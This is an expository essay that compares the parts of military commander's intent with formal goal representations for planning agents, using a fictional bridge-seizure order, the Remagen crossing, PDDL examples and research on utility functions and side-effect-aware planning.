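# Commander's intent as agent goals: representing purpose, key tasks and end state in the design of autonomous agents

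## The three parts of commander's intent and the parts of an agent's goal

Commander's intent is a short statement in which a military commander tells subordinates what an operation is for and what result it should produce. It matters most when the plan no longer fits the situation, because subordinates who know the intent can work out something else to do instead of stopping to ask for new orders. In *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on how its commanders direct their forces, the statement has up to three parts: the purpose of the operation, the key tasks the force must perform, and the end state it should leave behind.

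Designers of autonomous agents (programs or machines that choose their own actions) have a similar problem. They specify what they want in advance, but the agent then encounters circumstances the specification doesn't cover. Computer scientists have several formal ways of giving an agent a goal. The question is which of them can represent each part of a commander's intent, and what they leave out.

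### Why armies issue a statement of intent

The U.S. Army assumes that war is chaotic and that no plan can cover every possibility. The enemy may do something unexpected, a road may become impassable, or units may use up supplies faster than estimated. No one person knows enough to make every important decision, or has time to make them all. The leader on the spot often sees the situation better than headquarters does. So the Army wants commanders to specify the results and let subordinates choose the methods, an approach it calls mission command.

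The idea is much older than the manual. Prussian reformers began working towards it after Napoleon beat their army at Jena in 1806, and the German army wrote it into its regulations in 1888. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, held that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The American field regulations of 1905 advised that if an order will take a long time to arrive, or if its writer cannot foresee the circumstances in which someone will carry it out, the writer should avoid detailed instructions, stress the object and leave the means open. This advice applies fairly well to autonomous agents, because most instructions to them are given under such conditions.

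The U.S. Army offers an exchange of letters from April 1864 as a model. Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman that he wanted Joseph Johnston's Confederate army broken up and the enemy's war resources damaged, as far into the interior as Sherman could get. He declined to lay down a plan of campaign, but he explained that he meant all parts of the Union army to work together. Sherman replied six days later that he would also keep Johnston too busy to send any troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Grant had not listed that task, at least in the letter as the Army reprints it, but Sherman could work it out from the reason for the campaign.

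A written paragraph of intent may not reliably produce that sort of understanding. In *Commander's Intent Redux* (February 2025), the Canadian infantry officer Rolls argued that armies should drop the paragraph, since commanders fought the wars of the twentieth century without one. He draws on two American studies. The psychologist Gary Klein examined 35 intent statements from units training at the Army's National Training Center. They ranged from 21 to 484 words, and by Rolls's account only 19 percent gave the purpose. Lawrence Shattuck, a professor at West Point, had battalion commanders and their staffs write orders, passed the orders to company commanders, and then changed the situation. The company commanders' responses matched what their own battalion commander thought reasonable in 11 of 32 cases.

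That is a poor score from a small sample. Rolls reports no comparison with company commanders who had no intent statement, so the figure cannot show whether the statement helped. It does show how much can go wrong even between officers who share a profession and a vocabulary. Rolls agrees that orders should state a purpose, but he disagrees with current practice about where to put it. He wants it in the mission statement, the sentence of an order that gives the unit's task and the reason for it, and he wants a purpose attached to every task that a subordinate receives.

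### Purpose, key tasks and end state

The Army's definitions come from the 2019 edition of its manual ADP 6-0. Stenson and Crisco (2019), in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, reported its release that August. No newer edition seems to have replaced it by the end of 2025. That December, Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, still treated it as current doctrine and cited the July 2019 text. They also cited the March 2025 version of the Army's operations manual, so they were not citing old editions out of habit.

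The U.S. Army takes its formal definition of commander's intent from the doctrine that all the American services share. The definition covers only "the purpose of the operation and the desired military end state". Key tasks appear one paragraph later, in a list of what the statement of intent may include, and commanders choose their own format. The three-part version is therefore customary rather than required, and the Army has in the past dropped key tasks from the list and later restored them. During planning, the staff develops courses of action from the statement. During execution, the statement sets the limits within which a subordinate may act on initiative. It should fit in a brief paragraph so that soldiers two levels down can remember it without the order in front of them.

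**Purpose** is the part that readers most easily misunderstand, because an order's mission statement already gives the immediate reason for the unit's task. The purpose in the commander's intent is broader and relates the unit's operation to what the higher commander is trying to do. An article in Small Wars Journal calls this the "expanded purpose".

A sample order that Rolls drafted shows the difference, although he would not put the broader reason in a separate paragraph. A battle group, which is a force built around a battalion, must seize two crossing points so that a second battle group can pass through. Their brigade wants the second battle group to capture an objective called Cobra so that a division can then move through. The immediate reason for seizing the crossing points is to let the second battle group past, and the broader purpose is to get the division forward. If both crossing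 points turn out to be useless, an officer who knows only the immediate reason has little to go on, but one who knows the broader purpose can look for another way to help the division forward. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* makes roughly this point when it treats the purpose as the enduring portion of a mission, which still guides action after the tasks have changed.

**Key tasks** are, in the U.S. Army's words, the "significant activities the force must perform as a whole" to reach the end state, such as controlling certain terrain or having a particular effect on the enemy. The commander does not assign them to any particular unit by listing them, though a unit may infer from them a task it was not explicitly given. When an opportunity appears or the plan no longer fits, subordinates use the key tasks to keep their efforts directed toward the end state. The Army also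 expects the commander to give the purpose of each key task, a detail that is easy to overlook.

The **end state**, as the U.S. Army defines it, is a set of "desired future conditions". A commander can describe it by stating the friendly force's condition in relation to the enemy, the terrain and the civilian population. Two features of the end state matter for machines. An observer can in principle check its conditions one by one, and those conditions should hold when the operation ends. How the force got there and what happens the next day fall outside the end state unless the commander writes a condition covering them.

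### The river order

The following fictional order has the same three parts as a real statement of intent and is short enough to translate into several formal languages. It is for an infantry company, which has roughly a hundred soldiers or somewhat more.

> **Purpose:** A relief column reaches a cut-off town by noon.  
> **Key tasks:** Clear the north road. Control the ridge above North Bridge. Gain control of a crossing.  
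> **End state:** By 0600 the company holds North Bridge, the bridge can carry trucks, and no opposing force is within range of it.

("It" in the end state is the bridge.)

The same company's mission statement might be to seize North Bridge in order to open a crossing. The purpose in the river order extends beyond the crossing to a column that the company does not command and a town that it may never see. The company's part ends at 0600, six hours before the column's deadline, and none of the three end-state conditions concerns the column. The commander assumes that trucks will come and that they will be able to cross the river if the bridge is sound and in friendly hands.

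The key tasks fit the Army's definition. None of them ties the ridge to a particular platoon, so if the platoon on its way there gets stuck on the north road, another platoon's leader still knows that the company needs the ridge and can go. The last key task is less specific than the end state, because it requires the company to control "a crossing" and only the end state names North Bridge. A human reader would hardly notice the difference, but someone translating the order for a machine has to decide whether it means anything.

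### What a planning agent works with

A planning agent is a program that works out a course of action before it acts. Its designer gives it a description of the current situation, a list of the actions it can take, and a goal.

A state is a description of a situation at one moment. For the river order, a state would record who holds North Bridge, what weight the bridge can bear, where the opposing forces are, whether the north road is clear, and what time it is. The agent can reason only about facts that the state can represent. If the designer leaves out the position of the relief column, the agent cannot work out whether the column got across, however well it plans.

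An action changes one state into another. Its description gives what must be true before the agent can take the action and what the action makes true or false. For example, repairing the deck of North Bridge requires engineers at the bridge, and afterwards the bridge can carry trucks. In the simplest case, a plan is a sequence of actions. The agent predicts the result of a plan by starting from the present state and applying the actions in order.

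The simplest kind of goal is a goal condition, a formula *G* that is either true or false of a state. A plan with final state *s* solves the problem only if *G*(*s*) is true, and any plan that meets this test is a solution. One plan might put the company on an intact bridge at 0300 with nobody hurt, while another gets it there at 0555 after its own artillery has wrecked half the town. If both leave the three end-state conditions true at 0600, both are solutions, and the goal condition gives the agent no reason to prefer one. Likewise, a plan that ends with the company holding a bridge strong enough for cars but not for trucks fails just as completely as one in which the company never leaves camp.

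To tell such plans apart, the agent needs a way to compare outcomes. An outcome is the whole course of events that a plan produces, with its side effects and costs, and not only the state at the end. A preference ranks outcomes from better to worse. (In the languages that researchers use for planning problems, the word also has a narrower sense: a condition that a plan may violate at a stated penalty.)

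A ranking of outcomes is still not enough to choose between plans when chance is involved. Suppose one plan is certain to get the relief column across the river at 1100, while another has an even chance of getting it across at 0900 and an even chance of failing altogether. The agent may know that 0900 is better than 1100 and that 1100 is better than never, but it can't tell from this whether the gamble is worth taking. A utility function solves the problem by assigning a number to every outcome. The agent multiplies each number by the probability of its outcome, adds up the results for each plan, and picks the plan with the highest total. If 0900 scores 100, 1100 scores 90 and never crossing scores 0, the gamble totals 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so the agent picks the certain crossing, which totals 90. If 1100 scored 40 instead, the agent would pick the gamble, so somebody has to judge how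 much risk is acceptable when setting the scores.

Each part of the intent has an obvious translation into this vocabulary. The end state becomes a goal condition, and the agent must find a plan whose final state satisfies every part of it. The key tasks become required subgoals, and a plan is valid only if it achieves each of them along the way. The purpose can become a utility function or preference that the agent uses to compare outcomes. Alternatively, it can become the reason for the goal, which the agent keeps only as long as it believes that reason.

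The end state matches its translation almost word for word, since the Army already defines it as a set of conditions at a particular moment. Key tasks match less well, because a list of subgoals has no obvious place for the purpose that the commander gives with each task. Doctrine writers also disagree about which part of the intent governs the others, and armies have their own rules on when a subordinate may depart from an order. Translating the parts does not automatically capture the disagreement or the rules. Purpose has two candidate translations because the company commander at the river uses it both to choose among ways of getting the column to the town by noon and to tell when North Bridge is no longer worth holding.

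## How a stated end state and its purpose come apart

The commander who wrote the river order wants North Bridge only because, on the facts expected at the time, a company holding a sound bridge at 0600 would get a relief column into the town by noon. That forecast rests on assumptions the order leaves out: trucks can drive on from the bridge to the town, no easier crossing is open, the people in the town will still need help at noon, and the fighting will not itself close the road. If all of these hold, the company can concentrate on the bridge without thinking about the town. If any of them fails, the company can still meet the three end-state conditions at 0600 without helping anyone.

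It still makes sense to write an end state, because the company can bring it about and check it for itself. The end state stands in for what the commander cares about, and this works well as long as the commander correctly forecasts that reaching it will achieve the purpose.

A divergence occurs when reaching the end state and serving the purpose call for different actions. Divergence differs from vagueness because everyone may agree on exactly what the end state requires and still see that the purpose requires something else.

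### Crisis, catastrophe and opportunity

Most of the American debate about commander's intent concerns what a commander should put into the statement. In *Initiative and Intent*, a monograph he wrote in 1997 as a U.S. Army major, Ryan asked instead what subordinates need to know to act well without orders. He thought the answer depended on what had gone wrong or right, and he distinguished crisis, catastrophe and opportunity.

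His example is a task force that has to open a gap in the enemy's defences. One team provides supporting fire, another makes the gap, and a third attacks through it. In a crisis, only part of the plan fails. For example, if the enemy delays the team that was to make the gap, the supporting team may arrive first and see that waiting would mean giving up the mission. It starts on the gap with its limited equipment, while the assault team takes over the supporting fire. The teams are still carrying out the original plan, but in different roles. This requires them to know each other's roles and how those roles fit together in time and space.

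In a catastrophe, a large enemy force appears on the flank and the plan to open a gap no longer applies. The radios still work, but the team leaders have to move before their commander can understand the situation. In Ryan's scenario, what they do in the first few minutes shapes the next eight to twelve hours of the battle. Knowing who was supposed to support whom does not help them much.

An opportunity can make the plan just as irrelevant. The lead team reaches the enemy's defences and finds that it can go round them and has time to seize a bridge, important to the brigade, a few kilometres further on. Its leader may not try unless he knows that the bridge matters. Ryan adds that the brigade may need only troops on the other side of the river, not the bridge itself, and a leader who knows that can use any crossing he finds.

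To prepare subordinates for catastrophes and opportunities, Ryan wants them to know the force's overall purpose and the results that remain essential even if the whole plan collapses. He also wants commanders to word those results broadly. A commander could ask for an open flank for the main attack and an enemy unable to counterattack from the west, instead of telling the force to breach the defences, destroy the enemy's reserve and pass the main attack through. Subordinates might achieve those broader results without breaching the defences.

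Better wording can only partly fix this problem. If the river commander had written "a bridge" instead of "North Bridge", the company could have used any bridge, including one whose road goes nowhere useful. The commander could keep broadening the end state until it read "the column is in the town by noon". That would match the stated purpose, but the commander needed an end state that the company could check at 0600 and achieve alone, and this one would be neither.

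### The bridge at Remagen

Ryan illustrates the opportunity case with the American crossing of the Rhine at Remagen in March 1945. As he tells it, the leaders there had orders to seize a heavily defended bridge and became so absorbed in the attempt that they nearly ignored a second bridge, which they could have taken without a fight.

*The Remagen Bridgehead*, a study that the U.S. Army's Armored School compiled from interviews and unit reports, shows that events went differently. Nobody had specific orders to seize a bridge over the Rhine and attack eastward. The 9th Armored Division was to advance east to the Rhine, then turn south and establish crossings over a smaller river, the Ahr, on its way to link up with the Third Army. Shortly before one in the afternoon on 7 March, one of its task forces came out of the woods above Remagen and saw a railway bridge still standing. The Germans fired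 on the attackers from both banks and set off two explosive charges, one of which blew a thirty-foot hole in the bridge. American infantry crossed anyway and reached the far bank at 3:50.

At about that moment the task force's parent formation, Combat Command B, received a radio order to abandon missions to the east and go south along the near bank of the Rhine. At 4:15 its commander, General Hoge, received another order to cross the Ahr, advance about five kilometres and halt. He kept building up the bridgehead until he could confer with the division commander, General Leonard. By 4:50 Leonard had told him to secure and expand it.

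Ryan's history is less reliable than the lesson he draws from it. Hoge and Leonard had agreed beforehand that Combat Command B would seize the bridge if it was passable, and they had told the task force. The night before, the corps commander had told Leonard by telephone that taking it would earn him a place in history. So the officers at Remagen already knew that their superiors would value capturing the bridge more than the assigned result, although it was not in their orders. Ryan wants commanders to pass down this sort of information.

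The Armored School also stresses that the decision was much less obvious than it looks in hindsight. Few places along the Rhine were worse for a large crossing. Rough wooded hills rose for five kilometres behind the far bank, only one main road led into Remagen from the west, and nobody had stocked supplies there. The Allies were planning their main assault well to the north, near Wesel, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Capture of the Bridge at Remagen*. The bridge could easily have collapsed, leaving the troops on the far side to be destroyed. Ignoring it and continuing to the Ahr would have been the easy choice and would have accomplished the assigned mission.

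In his foreword to the study, Leonard asked whether anyone would have severely criticised the commanders if the bridge had collapsed a day or so after the first troops crossed. He hoped readers would say no. The bridge did collapse, ten days after the crossing. His question is worth asking about anyone who departs from a stated result, because the decision can be right given what they knew and still end badly.

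### Five cases on the river order

At Remagen, nobody could be sure that crossing the Rhine there would serve the larger aim. The following cases stipulate the facts to remove that doubt. Each is a separate variation on the river order, and in each the company can tell the column which way to go.

1. **South Bridge is open.** At 0200 a patrol finds South Bridge intact, unguarded and strong enough for trucks, with a good road to the town. Opposing troops defend North Bridge in strength. If the company secures South Bridge and leaves North Bridge alone, the column arrives in time, but the end state is false at 0600.

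2. **The road beyond is ruined.** The company can take and hold North Bridge, and all three end-state conditions will be true at 0600. But shelling has destroyed the road between the bridge and the town. Trucks cannot get round the damage and engineers cannot repair it by noon.

3. **The town is empty.** At 0300 the company learns that everyone in the town has escaped by boat. The company could still take the bridge, but the column would find nobody to relieve.

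4. **The ridge no longer matters.** The opposing force has left the valley and cannot return before noon. Putting a platoon on the ridge would complete a key task, but the company needs those soldiers at North Bridge to help make it fit for trucks by 0600.

5. **The method blocks the column.** Opposing troops hold a village just across North Bridge. The company can drive them off by shelling the village or by clearing it on foot, and either method will achieve the end state on time. Shelling will also fill the only road to the town with rubble, which nobody can clear before noon.

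South Bridge is an opportunity in Ryan's sense. It also makes the loosely worded last key task conflict with the end state. A company commander could cite the task's phrase "a crossing" to justify going south, or cite the end state to justify attacking North Bridge.

The ruined road has a rough historical parallel in Operation Market Garden, which appears in the 1993 edition of *Operations*, the U.S. Army's main field manual. In September 1944 the Allies tried to seize three successive bridgeheads and thrust deep behind the German lines. The Germans kept the last bridge, at Arnhem, and the attack lost its momentum. The other bridges were worth far less as a way into Germany without that last one.

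If the town is empty, the purpose in the river order is still achievable when taken literally, since nothing prevents the trucks from driving in by 1130. Any sensible officer would call this pointless, because they assume something the order never states, that people in the town need help. Ryan's account allows for such further reasons, since he links the purpose of each operation to the aims of the level above, and ultimately to a political aim. But he relies on purpose to stay fixed and give direction after the plan has failed, and none of his three circumstances covers a case where the purpose itself no longer applies.

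When the ridge no longer matters, the end state and the purpose still agree, and only the key task of controlling it no longer serves them. An agent that treats every listed task as compulsory will still lose soldiers or time on the ridge. The river order includes no reason for this task, so the company has to guess that the point was to keep hostile fire off the bridge.

The blocked column differs from the other four cases because it can occur even if the commander predicted the enemy, the weather and the state of the road perfectly. The company had two methods that satisfied the end state equally well, and its choice between them caused the problem. In the ruined road case, no choice of method at North Bridge could have helped.

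None of the five is a crisis in Ryan's sense. If one platoon gets stuck on the north road and another goes to the ridge instead, the company has changed who does what, but the parts of the order are still consistent with each other.

### Three plans with uncertain results

Real subordinates rarely know which case they are in. Suppose that at midnight the company has unconfirmed reports that South Bridge has few or no defenders and that shelling has damaged the road beyond North Bridge. The company commander considers three plans and estimates, for each, the probability that all three end-state conditions will hold at 0600 and the probability that the column will reach the town by noon. The figures are invented.

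| Plan | What the company does | Probability of end state | Probability of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Attacks North Bridge with everything it has | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Split | Sends part of its force to each bridge | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| South | Goes to South Bridge and leaves North Bridge alone | 0 | 0.9 |

North concentrates the whole company on the bridge named in the order, so it is the most likely to achieve the end state, but the column may then get stuck on the road beyond. Split weakens the attack on North Bridge but gives the column a second way over. South abandons the end state but is the most likely to get the trucks through. The probability of achieving the end state therefore falls from North to Split to South, while the probability of achieving the purpose rises.

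The table gives only limits on the probability that a plan achieves both the end state and the purpose, because the exact value depends on how often the two successes occur together. If the end state has probability *p* and the purpose has probability *q*, the probability of both is at least *p* + *q* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p* and *q*. For North, the lower limit is 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3 and the upper limit is 0.5. Split has the same limits, so a company commander who hoped to satisfy the whole order could not choose between the two plans on these figures.

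The limits also show how much less reliable the original forecast has become. Under North, the company reaches the end state with probability 0.8, but the probability that it does so and the column also arrives is at most 0.5. There is therefore a chance of at least 0.3 that the company meets every condition of the end state and achieves nothing for the town. If the company reaches the end state, the chance that the column gets through is at most 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625. That chance was presumably close to 1 when the commander wrote the order, since there would otherwise have been little reason to ask for North Bridge.

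### Which part governs in doctrine

The company commander has to know which column of probabilities matters more to choose among the three plans, and American doctrine writers have not agreed on this.

The U.S. Army's 1993 definition of commander's intent emphasized the end state. It begins by stating that the intent "describes the desired end state", and the statement is meant to keep subordinates focused on that end state even after the plan no longer applies. The next sentence calls the intent an expression of the operation's purpose. The definition shows no sign of a tension between the two, and there is none as long as the forecast is right. According to Ryan, the glossary added that the intent should describe how the end state would help the force move on to future operations. That addition would help with the ruined road, because a company told that trucks must cross next has a reason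 to look at the road beyond the bridge.

The Marine Corps went further in a definition that the president of Marine Corps University approved and Ettore, a Marine captain, reported in *Commander's Intent Defined*. The statement of intent must include the end state of the battlefield, covering the commander's own force, the enemy and the terrain, but the purpose is optional. Ettore expected that commanders short of time would usually give only the end state. His own samples are better than this rule, and one of them includes a purpose, asking a unit to block the enemy north of a road "in order to" let another company move freely to its objective. A lieutenant who knows this purpose can tell that blocking is pointless once the other company has arrived.

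In 1997 the Army, too, made the broader purpose optional in its manual on staff work. According to Ryan, commanders' intent statements had become far too long, and a general ordered a rewrite to shorten them. Some of those working on it thought that a purpose in the intent merely repeated the "why" of the mission statement just above it. Others replied that the purpose in the intent is broader. Neither side prevailed, so purpose stayed in as an option. Ryan called this "a serious mistake" because he considered the overall purpose the most important thing the statement could contain. The Army seems to have moved closer to his view since then. The U.S. Army's *ADRP 6-0* (2012) describes achieving the broader purpose of a task as the central idea of the German command tradition from which mission command descends, and by 2019 purpose was again part of the formal definition of intent.

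Other Marine writing favours purpose. In *Warfighting*, the U.S. Marine Corps' statement of its basic philosophy, every mission consists of a task and the intent behind it, and the intent is "predominant" because it lasts longer than the task. For example, a unit may be ordered to control a bridge to stop the enemy from escaping across a river. If the enemy finds a ford, a unit that stays on the bridge completes its task but does not fulfil the intent. Downes (1993), in *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent*, concluded that subordinates who realise their mission will accomplish nothing should go back to the intent and work from there. He wanted the Marine Corps to stop teaching that accomplishing the mission is the most important objective.

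This falls a little short of directly contradicting the end-state definitions, because the Marine writers mostly compare purpose with tasks and say much less about a subordinate who must choose between the purpose and the end state. Definitions of intent have also shifted. Scace (1996), in *The Operational Commander's Intent*, quotes an earlier version of the Marine philosophy in which intent was the "desired result" of an action, which a reader could take to mean the end state. Downes defined intent as what the commander means to do to the enemy and how the enemy will react, which is not quite purpose or end state.

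Scace argued that an end state does not convey a commander's intent by itself. His example was the American invasion of the Philippines in 1944, where the order described objectives to secure as bases for later operations. He suggested that a fuller statement, with the commander's view of how the enemy would respond, might have kept Admiral Halsey from chasing the Japanese carriers and leaving the landing force exposed. This is a guess, since he offered no evidence of what Halsey would have done with such a statement. Scace also opposed defining intent by its purpose, because he thought this would only confuse it with the mission.

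Still, the Marines' reason for ranking purpose above tasks also applies to end states. A task can become obsolete because someone chose it based on a forecast, and the river commander chose North Bridge the same way. "Seize North Bridge" is a task in the company's mission statement, and "the company holds North Bridge" is a condition in its end state. A change in the facts that makes the task obsolete should make the condition obsolete too.

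One way to avoid the dispute is to define the end state as the conditions that, once satisfied, accomplish the purpose, as the 2001 Marine Corps Association article does. In its example, the purpose is to restore the border of a country called Blueland, and the end state is a defeated enemy group with friendly forces positioned along the border. Under this definition, reaching the end state always accomplishes the purpose, so holding North Bridge with a ruined road beyond it was never the real end state. The company at the river cannot use that definition at 0300, because it has only the three conditions that the commander wrote down.

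## End state as a goal condition

The river order's end state can be written as a goal condition with little change. Classical planning, the simplest branch of the field, has a standard way of writing such conditions.

### The river order in a planning language

Classical planning assumes that the agent knows the initial state completely, that every action has exactly one result, and that only the agent's actions change the world. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of such a problem, known as STRIPS after an early planning program. The definition has four parts: a set *F* of facts that might be true, an initial state *I*, a set *A* of actions, and a goal *G*. A state is the set of facts that are true in it, and any fact not in the set counts as false.

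Each action *a* has a list of preconditions, Pre(*a*), a list of facts that it makes true, Add(*a*), and a list of facts that it makes false, Del(*a*). The agent can take the action in a state *s* only if *s* contains every precondition. The next state is then

(*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*).

The planner removes the deleted facts, puts in the added ones and leaves everything else unchanged. A sequence of actions solves the problem if the final state contains every fact in *G*.

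Researchers usually write these problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Repairing a bridge could look like this, where names beginning with a question mark are placeholders:

```
(:action repair-deck
  :parameters (?b - bridge ?now ?next - hour)
  :precondition (and (engineers-at ?b)
                     (clock ?now) (follows ?next ?now))
  :effect (and (can-carry-trucks ?b)
               (clock ?next) (not (clock ?now))))
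```

And this is the end state of the river order:

```
(:goal (and
  (clock h0600)
  (holds company north-bridge)
  (can-carry-trucks north-bridge)
  (out-of-enemy-range north-bridge)))
```

The last three facts are the commander's three conditions. The first one handles "by 0600". Basic PDDL has no clock, so in this version each action, including waiting, moves the time on by an hour, and the plan has to end at six. (Later versions of the language have proper durations and deadlines.)

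A STRIPS goal can list only facts that must be true, so the designer has to turn "no opposing force is within range" into a positive fact about the bridge and make sure that the right actions add and delete it. If the designer misses one of those actions, the planner could count the bridge as safe while enemy artillery is in range of it.

With the goal in this form, the planner can work backwards. Suppose the last action in the plan is to repair the deck between 0500 and 0600. That action supplies two of the four goal facts, the sound bridge and the time, so neither has to be true beforehand. Its own preconditions do have to be true. The planner therefore crosses two facts off the list and writes in that the engineers are at the bridge and that it is 0500. The general rule, called regression, is

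R(*G*, *a*) = (*G* \ Add(*a*)) ∪ Pre(*a*),

provided that *a* deletes nothing in *G*. If the planner repeats this step until the initial state contains everything left on the list, it has a complete plan.

Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, explain that a goal formula is useful because it defines success briefly and is much easier to communicate than a utility function. It also confines the search to facts and actions connected with the goal, and sets a horizon after which the planner has nothing more to work out. An arbitrary ranking of outcomes has none of these advantages. In the worst case, the planner has to construct two whole plans, generate everything that might happen under each, find out which is better, and then start again with no information about how to improve either. In the proceedings of three planning conferences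 from 1992 to 1996, Haddawy and Hanks found 67 papers that presented actual algorithms and defined success clearly, and 55 of those used a plain goal condition.

A goal condition is also easy to check. Another program, or a person working by hand, can run the plan through the action descriptions and see whether the four facts are in the final state. An observer at the real bridge can check the same facts at 0600. Neither check requires knowing about the relief column or sharing the commander's view of what the operation is for.

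### A utility function with two values

When actions have uncertain results, an agent may have no plan that is sure to reach the goal. It can instead choose the plan most likely to reach it. Haddawy and Hanks found that this policy agrees with maximising expected utility only if utility takes two values, a high one for every outcome in which the goal holds at the end and a low one for every other outcome.

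Half of the result takes one line of algebra. Let success be worth *u*₁ and failure *u*₀, with *u*₁ greater than *u*₀, and let *p* be the probability that a plan reaches the goal. The plan's expected utility is

*p* × *u*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *u*₀ = *u*₀ + (*u*₁ − *u*₀) × *p*.

Only *p* varies from plan to plan, so the plan with the highest *p* also has the highest expected utility. The ranking doesn't depend on how bad failure is, so it is the same whether success and failure are valued at 1 and 0 or at 1,000 and minus a million.

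For the other half, suppose that some successes are better than others. Taking North Bridge with few casualties is worth 100, taking it with heavy casualties is worth 60, and failing to take it is worth 0. One plan is certain to take the bridge with heavy casualties. Another has a 0.9 chance of taking it with few casualties and otherwise fails. The first plan is more likely to reach the goal, but its expected utility is 60 and the second plan's is 90. However small the difference between two grades of success, one can construct a pair of plans like this by making the risk of failure small enough. The same trick works if some failures are worse than others. So "more likely to succeed" can mean "better" for every possible pair of plans only if there are no grades at all. (On a particular short list of plans, a richer utility function may happen to give the same answer.)

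The company commander's three plans at midnight show the effect on the river order. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, North scores 0.8, Split 0.5 and South 0, so the agent picks North. South is the plan most likely to get the column through, but it scores the same as staying in camp.

The agent picks North because its utility function gives the same value to holding a bridge that trucks can use to reach the town and to holding one that leads to a crater, so the midnight reports of a damaged road make no difference to the formula. Having only two values does not alone explain the choice. "The column is in the town by noon" is also either true or false, and an agent that maximised the probability of that would pick South.

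The purpose would still make an awkward goal condition. The agent could not check it at 0600, and it would also be all-or-nothing, so a column that arrived at one minute past noon would count as a complete failure.

### The goal condition in the five cases

In the case of the ruined road, the planner finds a way to take the bridge and reports success. It makes this mistake because it works by regression, considering only facts in the goal or in the preconditions of actions leading up to it. The company's plan does not involve driving trucks from the bridge to the town, so the planner never checks the road, even if the designer included it in the state and a patrol has just reported it impassable. Restricting the search in this way makes it fast but leaves out the one important fact. The case of the empty town goes wrong in the same way, because nothing in the formula depends on anyone being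 there.

Even when South Bridge is open, the planner works only on North Bridge. If the defenders there are too strong for any plan to succeed, it reports that the problem has no solution. PDDL allows a goal of the form "there exists a bridge such that the company holds it", with the other conditions attached to the same bridge. With that goal, the planner could send the company south, but as with the looser English wording, it could also send the company to a bridge that is no use to the column.

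This representation leaves out the key tasks, so the planner sends soldiers to the ridge only if that helps make one of the goal facts true. The opposing force is gone from the valley, so North Bridge is already out of range and everyone can work on the deck. The planner does better here than one that treats every key task as compulsory, even though it has less information.

In the last case, the formula doesn't distinguish shelling the village from clearing it on foot, so the choice depends on another criterion. Many planners select the plan with the fewest actions. If shelling takes one action and clearing takes four, such a planner selects shelling, which blocks the column's road.

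### Adding to the formula

Haddawy and Hanks list what a plain goal condition cannot express. Achieving part of a goal can be worthwhile. If one of three library books is out on loan, the other two are still worth getting. Success can also be a matter of degree. In one of their examples, delivering three tons of rock to a depot is better than delivering two, but less than two is useless. Some goals concern the time before the end, such as keeping a condition true from noon until midnight. A plan may also reach the goal but use fuel that the agent can't spare. Haddawy and Hanks built a utility model around the goals to handle these cases, but there are also simpler fixes that keep the goal as a formula.

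A designer can also add conditions on what happens before the end state. PDDL3, a 2006 version of the planning language PDDL, lets a designer require that something be true always, at some point, or within a deadline. Steinmetz and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, studied a simpler form, in which a chosen condition must stay false throughout the plan. Their planner learns during the search which states inevitably lead to that condition, so it can abandon them early. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) similarly distinguishes transient goals, which an agent reaches and then sets aside, from invariant goals, which it must respect the whole time. For a self-driving car, reaching the destination is a transient goal and avoiding collisions is an invariant one. Sifakis also calls an agent's mission the "why" behind its goals, but he defines the mission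 as a set of goals, so the agent has no separate reason to consult when a goal stops making sense.

An avoid condition would help at the river. If the designer forbids any state in which the road from North Bridge to the town is impassable, the planner cannot shell the village. If the road is already ruined, every plan violates the condition from the start, so the company learns that something is wrong instead of receiving a plan for a useless attack. But the designer has to think of the road in advance, and could then have put it in the end state.

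Klassen and colleagues wanted a planner to avoid damage that nobody had specifically ruled out. They define a side effect as any change to the state that a plan causes and the goal did not explicitly call for. The crudest way to limit side effects is to change as few facts as possible, but they argue that whether a change is bad often depends on the other agents in the environment, so they also measure how a plan affects those agents. A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could have reached some goal before the plan ran and no longer can. It has a policy side effect if the other agent can no longer reach its goal in the way it was going to, even if another way remains.

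Their example is a robot truck driving to a factory. The truck leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily square. If it drives straight to the factory, it cuts off a beaver from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon from a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. By taking a different route and cleaning the right squares, it can leave two of the animals' three goals within reach, although the raccoon has to find a new path.

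Klassen and colleagues rewrite the planning problem so that an ordinary planner produces this behaviour. The agent has to reach its original goal and then take a special action that ends the real part of the plan. The planner then checks whether each of the other agents could still reach its goals from the resulting state. Each goal *g* that an agent *i* can no longer reach adds a weight *w*(*g*, *i*) to the plan's cost, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total cost.

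They tested the method on twelve small problems, some of which were near copies of one another. In five of them, ordinary planning left at least one other agent's goal out of reach. Planning to preserve goals kept every such goal within reach except in the truck problem, where the number out of reach fell from three to one. Changing as few facts as possible was less reliable. In the truck problem it reduced the number of unrequested changes from 17 to 13 without helping the animals, and in a floor-painting problem it put one goal out of reach that ordinary planning had kept within reach. All the methods took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning.

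This method protects what other agents can already do, but the company's job in the river order is to make something possible that isn't yet. The company acts first and finishes at 0600, and then a second agent, the column, tries to reach the town. The method seems to fit because shelling the village would put the column's goal out of reach and clearing it on foot would not. However, the definition counts a goal only if the other agent could have reached it by its own actions before the plan began. At midnight the column can't get over the river because no other crossing is open, so under this definition the column loses nothing if the company shells the village.

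A designer could drop that restriction and list the column's goal with a weight, because the rewritten problem does not require a goal to have been reachable at the start. The planner would then clear the village on foot. But the designer would have written the commander's purpose into the problem, with a penalty for failing it, and would no longer be relying on a general rule against side effects.

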